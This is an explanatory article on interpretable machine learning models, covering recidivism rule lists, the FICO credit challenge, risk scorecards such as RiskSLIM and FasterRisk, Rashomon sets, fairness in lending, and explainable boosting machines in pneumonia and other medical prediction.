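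Predictions sometimes became fairer as well. In the Broward County models where the rules decided the most cases, the team tightened the permitted difference between men and women from 25 percentage points to 5. Under one of the two methods, the average gap between the sexes fell from about 25 points to 18 in the share of reoffenders correctly flagged, and from about 22 points to 16 in the share of all people flagged. The improvements were not consistent across datasets, and the limit did not reduce the arbitrary differences between individuals.

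Equal coverage is also an incomplete goal. Unless there is also a minimum for overall coverage, as HybridCORELS allows, a developer can achieve it by moving people from the better-covered group to the black box, which helps nobody. A rule that a defendant can read may still be bad. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave to future studies the question of whether greater coverage improves people's understanding of decisions.

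On the Broward County records, Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between a complete rule list and a random forest, so a court could use the rule list alone and give every defendant a readable decision. A hybrid is easier to justify on data where complete rule lists predict noticeably worse.

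## Home loans: scorecards against black boxes in the FICO challenge

Much of the evidence that short rules can match COMPAS comes from Rudin's own group, which chose the data and the competing algorithms. For home loans, an outside company chose the data. FICO, whose credit scores American lenders use to assess applicants, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in April 2018, with partners that included MIT, Oxford and the US Department of Defense (FICO, 2018). FICO invited researchers to build and explain a model that predicts who will fall behind on a home-equity loan.

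### What FICO asked for

The dataset holds about 10,000 applications for a home equity line of credit, which lets homeowners borrow against the part of the home's value that exceeds the mortgage. Each application comes with 23 numbers from a credit bureau, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts, the percentage of accounts never paid late, and card debt as a share of the credit limit. The models had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account, and about half of the borrowers did. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, infer that FICO had screened the records for risky applicants, though it did not publish the screening rule.

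FICO also wanted the predicted risk to be monotonic in several inputs, meaning that it moves in only one direction as each of those inputs increases. Without this property, a bank might refuse someone for having a longer credit history than a person it accepted.

Accounts of the contest differ on whether entrants had to submit a black box. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* presents a later account in which the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain it, and one team "did not follow the rules". That team came mainly from Duke University and included Rudin. Its own paper from the time, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says only that the guidelines asked for explanations of the whole model and of single predictions, but not necessarily for a model that people could read. The team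 wondered whether it had served FICO's customers better than FICO, which might prefer to keep its formula secret.

### Duke's entry

The Duke team's model is an additive model with two layers. It first turns each input into a series of steps and gives points for each step. For example, one input is an "external risk estimate", where a higher number means a safer borrower. The algorithm learned these points for it:

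| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The team met FICO's monotonicity requirement by constraining training so that the points can only fall as the estimate rises.

The model then sorts the 23 inputs into ten subscales of one to four related inputs each, such as late payments or the age of accounts. Each subscale adds up its points and converts the total into its own probability of default. The second layer combines the ten probabilities:

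risk of default = *σ*(*b* + *α*₁*r*₁ + *α*₂*r*₂ + … + *α*₁₀*r*₁₀)

Here *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ are the subscale probabilities, *α*₁ to *α*₁₀ are nonnegative weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is the function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number *z* into a probability. In one demonstration case, the subscales for late payments (1.973) and the age of accounts (1.947) contributed most, and the predicted risk was 95.2%. A website lets visitors enter 23 numbers and open each subscale to see the arithmetic.

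The team also supplied shorter summaries, including a rule that holds for every past case it covers: the model predicted default for all 700 people with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and card debt of at least 73% of the limit. Another summary lists the four factors that contributed most to a prediction. In the demonstration case, two of the four are that the average account age is at most 48 months and that it is at most 69 months. The second follows from the first, so the applicant learns only three separate things, which shows that even an interpretable model needs someone to write a sensible list of reasons.

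A reader also can't trace the decision all the way back, because the external risk estimate itself summarizes other risk markers. The Duke model shows exactly how many points the estimate adds, but not how the bureau calculated it. An applicant who wanted to contest the points for a low estimate would need that calculation too.

### IBM's rules and the results

A team from IBM Research won first prize. Two undergraduates at New York University came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, and Duke received a separate recognition award. IBM's entry, like Duke's, was readable rather than a black box.

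IBM used the method described in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018). It produces a set of rules, which a person satisfies by meeting every condition in at least one rule. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the software starts with a handful. It finds the best combination of those, then looks for a missing rule that would remove enough errors to justify its length, and repeats this until it finds none. On small datasets, the software can prove that a rule set is the best of its size. With more than a couple of thousand records, it usually has to stop before proving this.

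*Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) later applied the same method to the FICO data to imitate a loan officer. The resulting policy has two rules for approval. One requires debt that is not high, along with three further conditions. The other requires low debt and no credit inquiry in the past two years. High debt alone is therefore enough for refusal. The two rules yield seven possible minimal reasons for refusal, few enough to print on one page.

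Chen and colleagues compared the models in ten rounds of training and testing, as in the CORELS experiments. The "prepared" inputs are the steps the Duke team created.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, prepared inputs | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), prepared inputs | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, prepared inputs | 73.1% | 0.800 |
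| Boosted trees (XGBoost), original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network, original inputs | 68.4% | 0.750 |
| IBM's rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between tests, so the top four rows are effectively tied. Preparing the inputs raised the neural network's accuracy by almost five points, more than any difference between those four models. This supports Rudin's claim that careful data work matters more than the choice of algorithm. However, the Duke team trained the black boxes itself, and a specialist might have made them slightly more accurate.

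IBM's rules lose two or three points of accuracy. Rudin reports their accuracy as 71.8% in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* and describes them as six questions. Their reported AUC of 0.62 looks much worse but is hard to interpret. For a model that outputs only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of defaulters it flags and the share of good borrowers it clears. When the two outcomes are about equally common, that average should be close to the accuracy, or about 0.71. The lower figure may therefore reflect how the Duke team turned the rules into a ranking.

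FICO considered explanations as well as accuracy when awarding first prize. It says the winner scored highest in an evaluation of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the prediction, and how long they took to read. This is little evidence of how well the explanations would serve a borrower. The challenge supports the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tidy credit files, but it provides no evidence on fairness between groups because none of the 23 inputs records race, sex or age.

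### How an algorithm learns a scorecard

Duke's model has too many steps to print on a card. An algorithm has to choose a few inputs and give them whole-number points to produce a model that fits on one.

The traditional shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients to integers. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first input loses almost a third of its weight. The last three drop to zero, although together they weighed about as much as the second.

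RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the three-line scorecards for Broward County and Kentucky, chooses the inputs and the points together. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, define the best card as the one with the lowest value of

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢsᵢ*)) + *C*₀ × number of inputs used

For each of the *n* people in the training data, *sᵢ* is the total number of points, including a fixed starting value that everyone receives. The outcome *yᵢ* is 1 for someone who defaults and −1 for someone who repays. The points must be whole numbers, typically between −5 and 5.

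The first part of the formula is the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes most. If the card gives a defaulter a 90% risk of default, the loss for that person is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. This loss depends on the predicted probabilities, whereas CORELS only counts wrong answers, so a bank using RiskSLIM can choose its cut-off afterwards. The second part is a penalty for length like the one in CORELS, and *C*₀ sets its size.

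Trying every card is impractical, so the software uses the shape of the logistic loss, which forms a bowl when plotted against the points. It calculates the bowl's height and slope at one card, which gives a flat plane that touches the bowl there and lies at or below it everywhere else. Many such planes together roughly approximate the bowl from below. This approximation is much easier to minimise, and its lowest value is a lower limit on the true minimum. The loss of the best card found so far is an upper limit. When the two limits meet, the software has proved that no better card exists.

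Ustun and Rudin combined these planes with the branch-and-bound search that CORELS also uses. On 50,000 artificial records with 20 inputs, an ordinary version of the method stalled and had a poor scorecard after six hours. Their version came within 10% of the best possible value in nine minutes and found the best scorecard in just under four hours.

FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality in order to finish within minutes on a laptop. It works in three steps:

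1. It builds up a short list of inputs one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage and allowing fractional coefficients.
2. It swaps inputs to find other short models that are almost as good.
3. It stretches each model's coefficients by a range of multipliers before rounding them, and keeps the multiplier that does least damage.

The output is a collection of scorecards for the user to choose from. In one example, two scorecards that predict whether a breast lesion is malignant used different inputs and had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859.

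### One applicant, from points to probability

The following invented card uses inputs like those in the FICO data. Its starting value is −3 and its multiplier is 2.

| Fact in the credit file | Points |
|---|---|
| External risk estimate below 70 | 3 |
| Card debt above half of the credit limit | 2 |
| Accounts less than four years old on average | 1 |
| Never late with a payment | −2 |

An applicant has an estimate of 66, owes 60% of the limit, has accounts that average six years old, and once paid late. The applicant gets 3 + 2 = 5 points. Adding the starting value of −3 gives 2, and dividing by the multiplier of 2 gives 1. The risk of default is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%.

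A bank would print the result of this calculation for every total, so that nobody needs a calculator:

| Total points | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 8% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |

If the applicant brought the debt below half the limit, the total would fall to 3 and the risk to 50%.

The multiplier makes the card more precise, and the card is no harder to use because the points are still small whole numbers. In RiskSLIM, which has no multiplier, each extra point multiplies the odds of default by 2.7, compared with 1.6 when the multiplier is 2. The scorecards for Broward County and Kentucky have a starting value of −2 and no multiplier, so one point means a 27% risk and two points mean a 50% risk.

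### Why small models often tie with large ones

One explanation for these ties is that many datasets allow a great many good models, and that some of them happen to be simple. The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. Its name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

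*R*(*F*, *θ*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

*F* is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. *L*(*f*) is a model's average error on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest error, and *θ* is the extra error the analyst will accept. If the best model gets 26% of cases wrong and *θ* is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that gets at most 27% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set as a share of the whole class.

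Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set makes a simple, accurate model likely. Suppose that every complex model in the class has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. A large set of good models will then probably include some of these simple ones. Simple models are also far fewer than complex ones, so one that does well on the training data is less likely to have done so by luck and should do about as well on new cases.

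The Rashomon set is often impossible to measure directly, so they suggest an easier check, which is to see whether several quite different algorithms perform about equally well. If so, the set may be large, and it is worth searching for an interpretable model. The FICO results fit this pattern, with the leading models of every type reaching an AUC of about 0.80 on the prepared inputs. But similar performance does not prove that the set is large. The proofs also assume that simple models lie close to complex ones, which an analyst usually cannot check in advance.

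The experiments support this. On all 52 public datasets tested, making the class of models more complex reduced the training error at first, but then reduced it little further while the share of good models in the class shrank. Beyond that point, extra complexity mostly adds models that fit the data badly.

Semenova, Rudin and others later extended this account to include noise in the outcomes. Of two borrowers with identical credit files, one may default because of a lost job, and no model can predict that from the file. A flexible model can still fit such chance differences in the training data, but doing so will not help it predict the next applicant's outcome. The noisier the outcomes, the wider the gap between a complex model's results on training data and on new data. An analyst who checks models on new data will therefore tend to choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the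 models are nearly as good as the best. Loan defaults and rearrests are both noisy. The argument gives little reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one when the inputs nearly determine the outcome, as in identifying the object in a clear photograph.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Models with nearly the same accuracy may refuse different people. Suppose two scorecards each assess 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The first approves 60 from A and 40 from B, and makes 50 mistakes. The second approves 55 from A and 45 from B, and makes 51 mistakes. Both approve 100 people, and their error rates differ by half a percentage point. But the disparate impact ratio (B's approval rate divided by A's) is 0.67 for the first and 0.82 for the second. A bank that looks only at accuracy would end up with the first scorecard and not learn that the second exists.

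In American lending law, the second card could be a "less discriminatory alternative". Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender whose model rejects applicants from a protected group more often can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The defence fails if another available model would serve that need comparably well with a smaller disparity. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which weakened the pressure on lenders to look for alternatives.

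Scorecards make it easier to search for a model with small gaps in approval rates between groups. A bank can compare the cards that FasterRisk returns and read the ones with the smallest gaps. With RiskSLIM, it can build a fairness limit into the search. Ustun and Rudin give the example of an 80% limit on disparate impact, which the software treats as another condition a card must meet. Because the result comes with a proof of optimality, comparing the best cards with and without the limit shows how much the limit reduces accuracy on the training data. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) adds fairness limits to the type of rules that won the FICO challenge.

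If a search finds no fairer scorecard, a fairer model may still exist, because the proof, like the certificate from CORELS, covers only one form of model and one list of inputs. A successful search can also mislead. If a bank compares thousands of scorecards and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap probably looks small partly by luck, especially when one group has few applicants. The bank needs to check the chosen scorecard on records not used in the search.

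The bank also has to know each applicant's group, which data like FICO's do not record. The mathematics does not determine how much extra error a card can make and still serve the lender's need comparably well. The second card qualifies if *θ* is half a percentage point but not if it is a quarter of a point. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), by staff of the French financial supervisor, considers the similar question of how a firm can distinguish customers by risk, as it must to stay in business, without creating unjustified inequalities linked to sensitive attributes.

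Choosing the second card would also deny loans to at least five people in group A whom the first would have approved, and give loans to at least five in group B whom the first would have refused. Most of them were presumably near the cut-off, where either decision was defensible. Publishing the chosen card would show the applicants it refused why they were refused, but not that an equally accurate card would have approved them.

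### A lender's data on which the models did not tie

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested accuracy and fairness together on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of these applicants, 15.2% defaulted within twelve months. The interpretable benchmark was a logistic regression that used none of the sensitive attributes as inputs.

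| Model | AUC | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The logistic regression approved applicants from a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group only two-thirds as often as others. Among people who would repay, the group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. The neural network was more accurate but widened the disparity. On this evidence the readable model was fairer, but its treatment of the group was still far from equal, even though the sensitive attributes had been left out.

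Correcting for the disparity raised the ratio much more than moving from the neural network to the logistic regression, which had improved it by only 0.09. One method, reweighing, changes the weight of each training record so that the weighted default rate is the same in every group. If a group has 50 defaulters in the data but would have 30 at the overall default rate, each of those defaulters gets a weight of 0.6. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. A second method, adversarial debiasing, trains another model to predict an applicant's group from the credit model's predictions, and penalises the credit model when the group predictions are accurate. It reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765.

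The two original models differ in AUC by 5.8 points, much more than the 0.6 points that separated the four leading models on the FICO data. This is evidence against a general claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy, but a plain logistic regression is a weak representative of them. On the FICO data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.771 with the original inputs and 0.801 with the steps that the Duke team prepared. An additive model might have narrowed the gap here too.

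The benchmark's probabilities also look poor. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), was 0.162. Lower is better, and giving every applicant the same 15.2% risk would score 0.129. A model with badly scaled probabilities can still rank people usefully, but a bank would need to recalibrate the probabilities before printing them on a scorecard.

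Lenders are moving towards data that suit scorecards less well. In 2026 Affirm, an American company that offers instalment loans at online checkouts, began using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that the model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history, whereas conventional scores rely on summary measures. Affirm says the model approves eligible people whom its older models declined, including some with no FICO score.

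Affirm compared the transformer with its own earlier models, so its claim does not show that an interpretable model would have refused the same people. More approvals also do not show that the new borrowers repay or that every group benefits. But the claim is plausible, and it points to a real limit of the FICO result. Chen and colleagues expected a tie in 2018 because each of the 23 inputs was already a meaningful summary, so the algorithm did not have to construct one. A raw sequence of payments and inquiries has no such summaries, so anyone building a readable model must first work out which patterns matter, and a scorecard can use only the patterns its designers have found.

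## Pneumonia risk: additive models in medicine

Scorecards and rule lists have to be short because people read them as a whole, but an additive model can be much longer because a reader can check it one curve at a time. The best-known argument for additive models comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, in which relying on the most accurate model might have meant sending home some of the patients in greatest danger.

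### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

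The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

The neural networks had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers could have repaired them, such as by retraining without the asthma input, but nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also got early, aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but changing a single weight corrected it.

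Accuracy tests could not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that counts asthma as protective scores better on them.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the project, with 46 facts about each. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in one of 56 graphs that a doctor could look through. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, which the team suspects are also due to early treatment. The heart rate graph looked so odd that the team checked the records and found no values between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

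### One patient's risk as a sum

The model has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fⱼₖ*(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

Here *p* is the chance of death, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The intercept *β*₀ is a starting value that is the same for every patient. Each *fⱼ* is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. If all the curves were straight lines and there were no other terms, this would be a logistic regression.

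Each *fⱼₖ* is a surface for a pair of inputs, which the software draws as a heat map. The pneumonia model uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs. One surface combines age and cancer to show an interaction that two separate curves cannot express. Among patients with cancer, the youngest were at highest risk, while among the rest the risk rose with age.

The example patient is an 86-year-old with asthma and a very high fever. The starting value and the amounts for age and fever below come from the paper, and the other two amounts are invented.

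| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.20 |
| Aged 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| All other terms together | 0 |
| Total | −1.25 |

The risk of death is 1/(1 + e^(1.25)), or 22%. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total becomes −0.85 and the risk rises to 30%. If the doctor decides that asthma is dangerous and changes the term to +0.40, the risk is 39%. The team shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one barely changes the general level of risk.

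Choosing the right value for the asthma term is harder than editing it. Deleting the term gives an asthmatic patient the same predicted risk as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is probably still too low if the hospital sends the patient home. The records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care, so the value has to come from medical knowledge. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate inputs, and their curves may include part of the same effect. Caruana and colleagues show how to make such repairs but do not report a trial of a repaired model on patients.

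### How the software learns the curves

The most widely used version of this model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Amsterdam later chose for checking welfare applications. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced the free software for it. Training works as follows, with pneumonia as the example:

1. The software gives every patient the same starting value, which matches the overall death rate, and sets every curve to zero.
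2. It takes one input, such as age, and fits a small decision tree to the current errors using that input alone. If patients over 80 die more often than the model predicts, the tree will raise their risk.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to the age curve. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.01, or 1% of the correction.
4. It recalculates the errors, moves on to the next input, and keeps cycling through all the inputs, for up to 5,000 rounds at the recommended settings.
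5. It then ranks all pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could remove, and builds surfaces for the best pairs.
6. It repeats the process on different random samples of the patients and averages the resulting curves. The differences between samples provide error bars.

To make a prediction, the software looks up the patient's value on each finished curve and surface and adds the results. Training in small steps and rotating through the inputs in a fixed order keeps the software from attributing a pattern shared by several inputs entirely to whichever comes first.

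### Accuracy then and now

Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. For the readmission problem, they trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
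| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs performed slightly better than the other models on the first problem and tied with boosted trees on the second. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because competing models have improved. They now include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training.

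In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. Earlier studies of this survey often reported AUCs near 0.89, and the team suspected target leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the outcome because it is a consequence of that outcome. Two of the 39 inputs looked suspicious: whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. Doctors often make such diagnoses and order such scans after a heart attack.

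| Model | AUC, all 39 inputs | AUC without the two suspect inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about five points, roughly ten times the largest difference between any two of the ten models afterwards. Target leakage is a fault in the data and can affect any kind of model. Concept leakage is specific to concept bottleneck models and occurs when the predicted value of a concept carries information beyond the concept's meaning. The asthma problem arose because treatment had changed the outcome that the model was learning to predict. It was not leakage of either kind, since doctors know about a patient's asthma before they treat the pneumonia.

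Before the comparison, the team decided to count the EBM as no worse than another model if it trailed by less than 0.005. The EBM met this criterion against all nine models. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

The result is solid for this survey, since all ten models lost less than 0.002 when the team applied them unchanged to 430,755 people from the following year. But a plain logistic regression was within 0.005 of the best model, so a more flexible model had little room to improve on it. The task is easier to justify as a benchmark than as medicine, because the models identify people who already know they have had a heart attack.

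Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested whether readable curves make a model easier to correct. With one threshold set to catch about 85% of all cases, the EBM caught 89.0% of cases in men but only 75.4% in women. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points, and it was almost the same for XGBoost, a black box. Deleting every term that involved sex narrowed the gap only to 4.3 points, because other inputs are correlated with sex. Adding a separate starting value for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point.

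Conventional methods reduced the gap just as well as editing the curves. Separate thresholds for men and women cut it to 1.3 points for the EBM and 1.1 for XGBoost, a black box. Editing the curves does, however, leave a record that an auditor can inspect. Equalising detection also widened the difference between the sexes in how often a flag was correct, from 3.8 points to 7.0, the same kind of side effect seen in the COMPAS dispute.

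The audit supports interpretable models most clearly in its test of explanations. The EBM's most important inputs can be calculated exactly, so the team could check whether LIME found them. Only about six of LIME's top ten inputs were in the true top ten, however many samples LIME used.

### Data on which additive models lose

The EBM does less well on broader benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, on which a random forest with default settings scores 1,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss.

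| Tuned model | Elo | Average possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,450 | 9.0% |
| EBM | 1,236 | 15.0% |

The last column compares each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. By these ratings, the EBM should beat the default random forest about four times in five and lose to CatBoost about as often. Stronger methods have since appeared. The report *TabAbax* (November 2026) compares 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets, and the foundation model Kumo-Tabular has an average rank of about six.

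An overall rating does not show which datasets cause the losses. The best evidence on that comes from *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026), which compared the EBM with tuned LightGBM and a new method, MJBoost, on 35 regression tasks. LightGBM had the best average rank (1.49), followed by MJBoost (1.80) and the EBM (2.71). MJBoost was significantly more accurate than the EBM on 21 tasks and less accurate on two.

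The largest losses had two main causes. The first was that some outcomes depend on three or more inputs jointly, which a sum of curves and two-input surfaces cannot represent. In artificial data with one kind of three-way dependence, the EBM's error was twelve times MJBoost's. When the outcome was purely a product of five or six inputs, the EBM did no better than always guessing the average. The second cause was categories with many possible values. In one dataset, how fast a computer game runs depends on the particular game, graphics card and screen resolution.

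On 32 tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, the difference almost disappeared. The average AUC was 0.895 for the EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM, although LightGBM's probabilities were slightly better. Most decisions about defendants, borrowers and patients are also yes-or-no. Cheon and colleagues designed one of the competing methods and ran the EBM on default settings, so the reported gaps may be too large. But tuning would not let the EBM's two-input terms capture interactions among three inputs.

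An additive model can predict less accurately than a tree ensemble, even when the medical outcome is yes-or-no. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that an EBM without pairwise terms matched boosted trees on average across ten datasets, with an AUC of 0.866 for each. But on one set of intensive-care records, a random forest predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.860, against 0.834 for the EBM. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) also tested an EBM without pairwise terms and found it behind XGBoost on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 2.3 points, with the largest gap on the German Credit loan data.

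Adding pairs of inputs can make an EBM much more accurate. In Koike's (2026) experiment on bicycle rentals, in *BAM*, they cut its typical error from 100 to 49. But the software may choose the wrong pairs. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, had a foundation model learn the data first, then gave the EBM the combinations of inputs that the foundation model relied on most. This method generally beat the standard ranking. On small regression datasets, the resulting EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost but behind the foundation model. Some of the combinations include three inputs, which makes them harder to draw than pairs.

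### Curves that are hard to check

A doctor found the asthma term easy to judge because it was a single number with a clear meaning. Many terms are harder to judge. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) gives the software's default as ten surfaces, while Koike's November 2026 paper gives it as five for every input. By Koike's figure, a dataset with 21 inputs could produce 105 heat maps in addition to its 21 curves. Koike adds that the individual shapes are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. On passenger records from the *Titanic*, the EBM's curves for age and fare jumped up and down with no evident trend.

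Koike addresses this by restricting each surface to a single smooth hill or valley. BAM (Bivariate Additive Models) adds up a small number of these surfaces, 15 in the main experiments, and selects the pairs of features automatically. On the *Titanic* data, three surfaces were enough to show, for example, that women in first class were much more likely to survive.

The simpler shapes usually make the model somewhat less accurate. BAM's AUC was 0.912 on census incomes, against 0.929 for an EBM with pairs, and 0.824 on diabetes, against 0.831. Its error on bicycle rentals was 66, against the EBM's 49. The result of training also depends on the random starting point, so Koike ran it ten times for each test and kept the model that best fitted the training data. Koike compares the plots but does not test whether people understand them better.

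Zhao and Welsch replace the curves with thresholds. In records of liver patients, one of their rules flags bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above that level, 58% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35% overall. A clinician can check such a rule against a textbook. Across their six datasets, the method's AUC was 0.3 to 1.7 points below the EBM's.

Smoother shapes can also hide mistakes that a reader needs to see. In the intensive-care data, Chang and colleagues found a sudden drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen equals 332. Doctors seldom order this test for healthier patients, and missing results had been filled in with the average, 332. The EBM showed the drop, but an additive model made of smooth curves blurred it and so underestimated the risk of patients who really had values near 332.

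The EBM's own method produces some of its jumps. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, and the EBM still learned a sharp jump at 225. The jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model could therefore be artefacts too. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first and different treatment of the very old the second, but they add that the second may be an artefact. Retraining on a different patient population would help to show whether the jumps are real, but fresh samples from the same hospitals would not reveal a distortion that the method produces every time.

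### Correlated inputs and different stories about bias

When two inputs contain much the same information, a model can split their combined contribution in many ways without changing its predictions. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%. The four largest contributions to the log odds were 0.31 for the number of hospital stays ever, 0.30 for stays in the past 12 months, 0.28 for the past six months and 0.21 for the past three months. A model that used only the 12-month count might give a similar prediction with one contribution of about 1.1. Each explanation would be correct for its own model, but a doctor could draw different conclusions from them about which inputs matter.

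When the feature is a protected attribute, this ambiguity affects what people conclude about discrimination. Chang and colleagues fitted several additive models to 6,172 of the Broward County records to predict reoffending. One model, with an AUC of 0.745, showed almost no effect of race, while another, built from smooth curves and with an AUC of 0.743, showed a strong effect. Both belonged to the same Rashomon set, so anyone who saw only one of them would have reached a confident but arbitrary conclusion.

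The difference comes partly from how each algorithm chooses its inputs. The model that showed no racial effect was a variant of the EBM that updates the curve for the most useful input at each step, instead of cycling through all the inputs. Strong inputs then absorb the effects of weaker ones that are correlated with them. A flat curve for race may therefore mean only that prior offences or age already provide the same information. The short rule lists for these data never selected race, possibly for the same reason.

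Models that concentrate on a few inputs can also predict less accurately for small groups. On census income data, the concentrated variant's prediction loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". Removing sex from the ordinary EBM raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. In the Broward County data, the variant's loss was 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, so this could be chance.

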